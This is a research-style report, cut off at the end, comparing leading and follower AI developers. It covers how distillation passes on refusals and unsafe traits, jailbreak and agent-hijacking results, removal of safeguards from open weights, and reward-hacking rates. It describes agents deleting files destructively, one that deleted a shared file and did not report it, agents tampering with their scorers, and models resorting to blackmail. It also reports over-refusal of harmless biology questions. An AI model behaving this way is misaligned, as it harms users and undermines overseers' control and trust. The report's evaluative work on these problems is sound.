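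The planted refusals did transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Students trained this way on ordinary instructions refused 19% to 86% of triggered requests. A company distilling its own model, or an open one, has those probabilities. A rival using a closed model through its public service usually gets only the text, and distilling from text transfers refusals least well.

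A refusal triggered by a code word is a crude substitute for one triggered by the danger in a request. But both appear only on certain prompts, so a student model trained without those prompts has little from which to learn the refusal.

Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues used harmless instructions to distill larger models from Meta, Google and Alibaba into smaller ones from the same companies. Both the teachers and the students had already been through safety training. After distillation, Google's small Gemma complied with 51% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 16%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 12% to 40% for Meta's small Llama and from 18% to 31% for Alibaba's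 small Qwen.

Training Gemma and Qwen on the same instructions without a teacher did about as much damage on those tests, so the teachers' caution gave the students little protection. A follower that tests for this damage can reduce it. Leaving out the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply removed most of the damage to these two models, although the students then gained less in usefulness.

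#### Whether other traits pass

Caution involves more than refusing dangerous requests. Tang and Yen's main experiment concerned a model's willingness to put people at risk in pursuit of a goal. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept such risks and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train smaller models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM. They then gave each smaller model a series of management decisions in which it could either meet its target or protect people from harm.

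Students of the cautious teacher avoided harm more often than students of the risk-accepting one. Alibaba's small model avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the risk-accepting one, and IBM's model did so in 52% and 28%. The cautious teacher's students also avoided harm more often than before distillation, so some caution had passed through ordinary science answers. The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and neither teacher's students did consistently better on tests of refusing harmful requests.

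Bad traits can pass in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two models' refusals by altering the internal activity associated with refusing. They then distilled each model into students of the same family, using only harmless prompts. In the most extreme test, a weakened Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, against 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The share of the damage that passed on was therefore

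(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

For Llama 2 the corresponding share was 0.32, and its students changed little until the teacher complied with well over half of the requests. These results apply most directly to someone who builds on an open model after others have removed its refusals. They apply less directly to a follower distilling Claude into its own model, because the teacher and student would come from different families.

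*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. They then had it do jobs that required no deletion, and discarded every record that mentioned deletion. Student models trained on the remaining records still chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 9% to 60% across training runs, so the average is uncertain. MiniMax allegedly collected similar records of agent work from Claude, and a follower that trains on such records could not rely on a word search to remove the leader's bad habits.

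These findings are easier to reconcile if whether a trait gets copied depends on how often it affects the teacher's ordinary answers. A general attitude to risk may slightly change the wording of many answers, whereas a refusal appears only when somebody asks for something dangerous. Mansurov and colleagues offer much the same explanation. It probably also accounts for König's result, because the researchers altered the teacher on every prompt, including the harmless ones.

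*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information less often than ordinary instruction-trained models, but gave stereotyped answers more often (10.5% versus 4.9% on harmless prompts).

The second premise is therefore true of refusals under ordinary conditions, but too strong as a claim about caution in general. A follower can also easily distil refusals on purpose by including dangerous requests and keeping the teacher's replies, so one whose model lacks refusals has skipped a step it could have taken. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes one such method. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students learned its safety behaviour without its excessive refusals.

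#### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Gaps in a teacher model's answers might also leave gaps in what a student model can do. UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leaders at building exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is the reason. According to the article, Moonshot may have trained mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, and few worked exploits would have reached the training data because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. These filters are separate from any refusals trained into Claude.

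This is a hypothesis, and it rests on an accusation that China's government denies. Timing may be a better explanation. Mythos Preview reached its level of exploit-building in April 2026 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so a follower four to seven months behind would not have caught up yet, whatever it trained on. Anthropic has also said that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If so, those models' filters did not keep such skills out of every follower's data.

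Even if the hypothesis is right, the protection may not last, because a follower can train a skill that was missing from its teacher's answers. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement through practice suggests this is possible.

### Work that depends on staff

A company can copy a filter quickly, but it needs people to notice when customers have found a way past it. For example, to counter distillation, Anthropic's staff linked accounts by their payment methods, timing and technical records, traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and shared warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

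Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, and the pattern was visible only by comparing tens of thousands of them across hundreds of accounts. Catching a criminal who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking requests takes similar skills. In October, eight months after first describing the campaigns, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new methods had reduced the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. A follower can read Anthropic's account, but it must hire its own investigators and learn what misuse looks like among its own customers.

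Much of the software is free, however. Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are downloadable models that classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and JailbreakBench supply harmful requests for testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for running such tests. University researchers with small budgets use these tools. For instance, Tang and Yen checked their training data with both Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard.

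Followers use such tools at least sometimes. Alibaba built one itself. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, reported results on HarmBench and other public tests. It also described a filter for the company's hosted service in which another DeepSeek model reviewed suspicious conversations. Z.ai, as already described, announced screening and monitoring when it launched GLM-5.3.

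Announcements and test scores are weak evidence about the human part of the work, because they don't show how many people read the alerts, how quickly a warning leads to a ban, or who can shut down a service at night. The third premise is persuasive for monitoring and incident response. For testing and simple filtering, the difficulty of copying is a poor excuse for a follower that does nothing.

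### Safeguards that remain in published weights

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over copies of it and makes refusals less effective, even when nobody has altered the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, who overcame this by repeating the request a few times. A company hosting the model could notice the repeated attempts and suspend the account, but nobody is monitoring a model on a private computer.

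The most promising response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological text. Refusal training offers far less resistance because it leaves the knowledge in the model, where an attacker can unlock it.

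The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its training left out. The strongest open models are also far larger than the ones in the experiment, and might work out more from the general biology that remains in the training data. Developers have to filter the data before the main training begins, so a company that builds on someone else's finished model cannot use this method.

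Distillation could also restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out of its training data. Mansurov and colleagues found small gains on science questions even when students trained only on number sequences generated by a teacher trained on the subject. One small model gained 3.5 points, but it gained 2 points from a teacher without that training, so little of the gain can have come from hidden knowledge. A larger danger is that a follower could filter its documents and then train on an unfiltered teacher's plain-language answers about biology.

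Filtering training data is less suited to preventing hacking. A developer can leave out papers on making biological viruses more dangerous and still sell a good programming assistant, but the knowledge needed to exploit a software flaw is largely the knowledge needed to repair it. GLM-5.3's progress through practice also suggests that a model that programs well can learn to hack without reading about it.

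Researchers have also tried to train refusals that attackers cannot remove. Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) retested two such methods and defeated them with small changes to how an attacker retrains the model. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for hacking, where no protection built into the weights has been shown to last. For biology, a follower that publishes its weights has at least one good option, if it chooses it early enough.

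### How easily an outsider can copy each practice

The practices below run roughly from the easiest to copy to the hardest.

| Practice | What an outsider needs | Ease of copying | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with public sets of harmful requests | Free test sets and software | Easy | Informs the decision to publish, but does not restrain users |
| Delaying release or limiting early access | A decision by managers | Easy | Ends when the weights are published |
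| Training on human feedback or written principles | Published methods, examples and a way to compare answers | Easy to start, harder to do well | Remains in the model, but users can often remove refusals |
| Training a model to reason about a safety policy | A written policy and a modest set of examples | Fairly easy, at least for small models | Remains in the model, but users can retrain it |
| Filtering requests and answers | Free classifiers, with regular updates against new jailbreaks | Easy to install, harder to maintain | Works only where the person running the model keeps it on |
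| Filtering dangerous material from training data | Control of the original training data and expert judgement about what to remove | Moderate, and only before training | Remains in the model, with the best evidence in biology |
| Monitoring customers and banning accounts | Investigators, customer records and experience of misuse | Hard | Does not reach downloaded copies |
| Responding to incidents | Trained staff with authority to restrict or withdraw a model | Hard | Cannot recall downloaded copies |

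## Safeguards: whether follower models refuse dangerous requests

Refusal training and simple filters are easy to start copying, but outside tests of follower models since 2025 have produced results that can look contradictory. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked one of Moonshot's newest models for help with chemical, biological and computer attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of the plain requests, and with up to 99.4% when they used a simple jailbreak.

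### Coverage, robustness and persistence

A model's safeguards can be judged on coverage, robustness and persistence. Coverage is the share of plainly worded dangerous requests that the model refuses. Robustness is how well its refusals hold up against jailbreaks. Persistence is how well they hold up once someone else has the weights and can alter the model.

Coverage, robustness and persistence each protect against a different kind of person. Good coverage stops somebody who acts on impulse and gives up at the first refusal. Only a robust model stops somebody who will spend an afternoon looking for a jailbreak on public forums. Someone with programming skills, rented computers and a copy of the weights can try to remove the refusals by altering the weights, and only persistence protects against that. A closed model doesn't face this kind of attack unless somebody steals its weights.

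Measured coverage also depends on what the testers ask. A model may refuse every question about nerve gas but still write software exploits on request.

### Late 2025

The first official comparison came in September 2025 from CAISI, which tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

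CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker instead of its user. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

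TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The results therefore don't cover the filter that DeepSeek described that month for its hosted service.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) covers more companies, using results collected in November from Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark. The best possible score is 1.

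| Model | SimpleSafetyTests (plainly dangerous requests) | HarmBench (a harder set of harmful requests) | XSTest (a check for needless refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

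On the simplest requests, DeepSeek was already within two points of the leaders, and only xAI was noticeably behind. On HarmBench, OpenAI and Anthropic scored clearly higher than everyone else, including Google. An American company with a closed model had the lowest score. The table leaves out Z.ai and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese followers, because Stanford had not evaluated their current models.

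### Spring and summer 2026

In April 2026, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and seven other institutions published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. They found that Moonshot's open model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests involving dangerous materials and cooperated more readily with people trying to misuse it. Since the models were similarly capable, Moonshot can't argue that its model was too weak to need the leaders' protections.

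The same team tested how easily the safeguards on Moonshot's model could be removed. With less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, one tester cut the model's refusals on a set of dangerous requests from 100% to 5% while keeping its core abilities. One of the institutions involved has a link to Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but any laboratory with the weights could check the result.

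DeepSeek's next generation resisted attacks no better than its last. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro published in May by the Californian research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A jailbreak published for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. Defending against a new jailbreak requires research, but a company can check in a few minutes whether an old one still works. DeepSeek either did not check or released the model despite the result.

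#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found more mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 questions about hacking, covering subjects such as sabotage and evading common defences, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It asked the model each question first without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions in both cases.

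CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may comply but write nothing useful. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers about hacking less detailed.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but still much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the models complied and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Some of the gap between the Chinese and American models may therefore come from incorrect answers that would not have helped anyone.

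GLM-5.2's best results were against hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, succeeded against it. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood this search better than the other open models but less well than the closed American ones. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

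Z.ai had a commercial reason to protect its agents against hijacking, since the person harmed by a hijacked agent is usually the paying customer. Refusing to help with a biological weapon protects strangers instead. A follower developer might well copy protections against hijacking sooner than refusals, which would fit the pattern in CAISI's results.

#### Kimi K3

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network, where it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure those models' full ability, so the test shows that Kimi K3 would attempt these tasks, but not how much more likely it was to comply than a leader's model in normal use.

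UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot was due to release the weights by 27 July. The two bodies probably tested a copy hosted by Moonshot or a partner, so running the weights privately is unlikely to explain the missing refusals.

### Two results for GLM-5.2

In August the safety nonprofit SaferAI reported a much worse result for GLM-5.2 than CAISI had. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both medical and weapons uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

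CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious questions about hacking but never refused in ten tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws. In each task, a model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. The instructions need not mention a victim or a crime, and a security engineer might do the same exercise to find out how serious a flaw is.

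SaferAI's hacking tasks seem to have been of this second kind, since they came from a benchmark that measures ability. SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use by design. Both results fit CAISI's explanation that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request is not openly malicious. The model appears to react more to a stated bad purpose than to the danger of the work.

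The results might also depend on how each tester accessed the model. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's service could come out differently, especially for safeguards. SaferAI appears to have used Z.ai's service. If so, any filters Z.ai had there did not block the tasks either, and the poor result could not be explained by testing the model outside the company's service.

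The exploit-building result matters more than the 30 questions to someone planning an attack. A careful criminal has no reason to tell the model what the exploit is for, and a finished exploit is more useful than an explanation of how exploits work. The 30 questions are a fairer test of whether Z.ai tried to make its model safe, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should refuse to answer them.

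### Western companies with weak safeguards

In July, FAR.AI tested four closed models from American companies under identical conditions, which helps show whether weak safeguards are confined to Chinese or open-weight models. It built a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as ones that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It then estimated how much a low-effort attacker would need to spend to find one.

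*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that developing a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every area tested, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, while an attack for hacking alone cost $24. Breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok. These costs are for searches with FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI says a skilled attacker would find many more ways to bypass the safeguards.

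Both xAI and Google keep these models' weights private, so open weights cannot explain these results. FAR.AI says that other developers already run defences against each weakness it found. It also says that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment.

Google is a leader in capability, so its result is an example of one leader lagging behind others on safety. It also makes any simple average of the leaders' safeguards misleading. Comparisons that use only Claude and GPT models to represent the leaders compare followers with the two best-protected companies.

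In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells security products, reports a similarly wide range among 15 closed models. Attacks made in a single message succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate for single messages, but its rate rose to 11% in conversation, and GPT-5.4's rose from 3% to 25%. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast each rose by more than 54 percentage points. Amazon's three Nova models were harder to break in conversation than with single messages, so not every follower shares this weakness.

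The success rate of attacks carried out over a conversation was 45 points lower with Grok's reasoning mode on. A customer who chooses the faster, non-reasoning mode to save money might not know that its protection is much weaker.

Open models from the West have had fewer outside tests. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the security firm Superagent and published in July, included one such model, Nemotron, from the American chip company Nvidia. The study found that Claude Opus 4.8 withstood adaptive attacks much better than all three open models, partly because of what those models revealed in the reasoning they wrote out before answering.

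Mistral's most visible step on safeguards in 2026 was to release Shieldstral, a small classifier that others can download to check text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it matches models seven times its size. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could use Shieldstral to block certain requests, but it does not stop an attacker who runs the same model without it.

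### Tests since September 2026

Moonshot's models have had the most attention this autumn. The BBC report *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) describes how the security firm Mindgard jailbroke two of them, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard's founder said that the jailbroken models would discuss any topic and even make unprompted suggestions. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing, was discussing the findings with Mindgard and had begun an internal review.

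Mindgard discovered the problem in July. On 9 November, Struppek and colleagues published their results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and their jailbreak worked in every area they tested. Four months after Mindgard's discovery, Moonshot was still offering a model that a simple jailbreak could defeat almost every time. This does not prove that Moonshot ignored Mindgard's warning, because the two teams may have used quite different techniques.

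Gray Swan, a security startup, now publishes jailbreak test results for many developers side by side. Its main measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts this chance at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon when the attacker wants help with chemical weapons, and at 2.9% and 6.2% for biological weapons.

Small differences in such rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

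1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons at least once in 20 attempts would be about 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 69% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Account bans should lower the real figure for a well-monitored service.

In Gray Swan's public contest in November, contestants tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest, at 11.4%, was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL from Nvidia, which is also an American company.

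### Whether the gap is closing

Follower models have largely caught up in refusing direct dangerous requests. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench in late 2025. A year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every direct request for help with an attack, and GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. The companies and sets of requests differ, but the direction is clear enough. The main exception is biology, where GLM-5.2 still answered many questions that American models refused.

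The evidence on robustness is much less encouraging. In September 2025, the American models in CAISI's test complied with 8% of requests that used a common jailbreak. DeepSeek had not reached that standard by May 2026, more than seven months later, and Moonshot had not reached it by November 2026, more than thirteen months later. These are minimum safety lags, and both are longer than the lag in hacking ability, where AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

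The comparison may overstate the lag, because nobody seems to have tried the jailbreaks of 2026 on the leaders' models of 2025, and some of those models might have failed too. This matters less for DeepSeek, because one of the jailbreaks that worked on its new model was already public.

Among the Chinese followers, Z.ai shows the best evidence of improvement. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, and no tester had reported that about a DeepSeek model. But Anthropic's researchers later got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in most of their simulated attacks. They used their own techniques, while CAISI used a fixed set of public ones. Both results could be correct if Z.ai had trained its models against well-known jailbreaks and little else.

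Leading developers have kept improving their safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain malicious requests, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. At that pace, a follower can improve steadily and still fall further behind. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (August 2026), from F5, another security vendor, reported that the capability gap between open and closed models was narrowing while the security gaps stayed the same. It ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

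The persistence of safeguards in open models has not visibly improved. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards removed. Most people who want such a model can therefore download one, without spending the $500 and ten hours that one tester spent removing safeguards from Kimi K2.5. CAISI accordingly treats its own refusal results for open models as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

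Between 2025 and 2026, the gap between leading and follower models closed for the requests that are easiest to recognise as dangerous, but it remained for people who make some effort to get around safeguards. The remaining gap matters more, because a person capable of causing mass harm would probably make that effort.

### Filters that the tests leave out

Defenders of follower models can object that many tests are lopsided. CAISI compared American models with their filters on against Chinese models without any. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index covering 56 models on 1 December, makes a similar comparison. It tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open models locally without added filters, on the grounds that a motivated attacker would use them that way.

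A leader's model can also refuse far fewer dangerous requests when its filters are removed. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November. According to the group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its biological filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while the versions with full protections refused every time. OpenAI received the preliminary findings on 30 October and by 6 November had supplied a new version that refused all such requests even without the filters.

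If OpenAI had published the weights of that early version, people would have downloaded a highly capable model that refused almost nothing on this subject. Because the service was closed, OpenAI had a second safeguard besides the model's refusals, and an outside tester gave it the chance to fix those refusals. A follower could arrange the same kind of test before publishing weights, while it could still fix the model.

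Some tests bear on followers' hosted services. FAR.AI says that anyone with API access to DeepSeek-V4-Pro could use the old jailbreak. The joint test of Kimi K3 probably involved a hosted copy, as explained above. These cases cover only two companies, but they suggest that the hosted services were not much safer, at least against these attacks.

A better experiment would run the same model with and without a filter and change nothing else. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close. It compared Moonshot's own service, with its filter active, to the published weights on another company's servers without a filter. But the model's reasoning was on in the first case and off in the second. Cisco's result for Grok suggests that reasoning alone can make a large difference, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

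### Testers with an interest in the result

A Chinese reader has good reason to be suspicious of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its instructions include assessing the AI systems of "adversaries". When it published the evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is unrelated to whether they would help an attacker.

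The suspicion is strongest about what CAISI chooses to test and how officials present the results, but its measurements have held up fairly well. Testers outside the American government reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek and Moonshot, and SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly than CAISI did. CAISI also reported results that do not help a case against Chinese AI, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. FAR.AI and Gray Swan gave some of their worst scores to American companies.

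Most of the independent testers are still Western, and several have commercial interests. Cisco and F5, for example, gain customers if companies worry about the security of their models. A study by a Chinese institute that tested American and Chinese models by the same method would add more to the evidence than another Western study.

Governments other than the American one may also find it harder to check the leaders. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK institute was not going to get access to the two companies' new models. If that continues, official British comparisons of followers with leaders will rely on the leaders' older models. The jailbreak resistance of the leaders' 2026 models will be no guide to that of their 2027 models.

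### The cost of refusing

High refusal rates count in a leader's favour only if the model still answers legitimate questions, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Artificial Analysis's index therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

In 2025, DeepSeek's poor HarmBench result did not come with greater helpfulness, at least as measured by XSTest, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. DeepSeek scored 0.95 on XSTest, compared with 0.97 for OpenAI and 0.96 for Anthropic.

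By late 2026, the leaders' caution was limiting their models' answers to harmless biology questions. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts, written by specialists with doctorates and sorted by risk. Some cover topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, and others cover ordinary biology that it thinks everyone should be able to ask about. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers from early October to early November. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts for most of that period, then about 57% after a change in early November. Most other models' scores stayed flat.

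A student with a harmless question about cells would have been better off with almost any model that refused less. The jump also shows that a refusal rate applies only to the date of the test. A company can make a hosted model refuse more or less often without renaming it, so two testers may publish different figures under the same model name and both be right.

In hacking, the trade-off is harder to avoid. Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's test would also have stopped a security engineer practicing with the same exercise, much as Claude's refusals hindered Hugging Face's staff after the break-in there. GLM-5.2 will build exploits, which helps both that engineer and a criminal. A follower could cite the engineer's needs to defend its lower refusal rate on hacking. That defense doesn't apply to the harms in Artificial Analysis' index, which deliberately covers only those with no legitimate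 use, or to a jailbreak that removes refusals on every subject at once.

Leading developers handle dual-use requests by checking who is asking. SecureBio's benchmark includes a middle tier of risky topics that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss. A company that hosts its model can allow a known laboratory to discuss those topics and refuse everyone else. The developer of a downloadable model must choose one level of caution for all users, and any user can then lower it.

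## Alignment: whether follower models cheat and deceive more

A refusal test measures how a model responds when a user asks for something dangerous. Alignment also includes how the model behaves when the request is harmless and nobody is attacking it. A coding agent may do its ordinary work honestly or delete the tests its code was supposed to pass, whether or not it refuses questions about explosives.

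Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 and three comparison models shows that a model's refusals can be a poor guide to its conduct. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the least harmful help of the four models. It scored 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.203 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a fictional scenario where the models could resort to blackmail, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 98 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

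Refusals and cheating come from different parts of training. Developers teach models to refuse using examples of dangerous requests. Cheating often comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. If a programming task has a faulty check, the model can learn to exploit the fault, which is called reward hacking. NIST says developers began to encounter this problem as they used more reinforcement learning to teach models complex work such as software development.

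Open weights are also less of an excuse here, because the developer can't blame a missing filter if a downloaded model cheats on its user's tasks.

### Gray Swan's comparison

The most useful comparison of leaders and followers is the reward-hacking test in Gray Swan's tracker, which went public on 1 December 2026 with results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

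| Model | Developer | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Closed | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among them | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
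| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The four open-weight models, all from followers, cheated more than those seven, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, places the models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

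But the two models that cheated most are closed and American, and one of them comes from Google, a leader. The cheating rates of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by 55 percentage points, more than the 43-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the worst open-weight model. Knowing that a model comes from Google therefore reveals very little about whether it cheats, and a company's position as a leader or follower can explain only part of the variation.

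On this test, the best open-weight model is only about one version behind Anthropic. Its rate of 16.6% is close to the 14.1% of Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. The worst open-weight model, at 44.1%, is much further behind.

All these rates are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The test therefore cannot establish that Anthropic's newest models cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon, or that Claude Opus 5 cheats less than the best open-weight model. But the gap between 4% and 44% is much too large to be due to chance.

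Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation of OpenAI's first-place result. Nvidia's model did badly even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on further tests. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so developers cannot train their models on them.

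### Other tests of cheating

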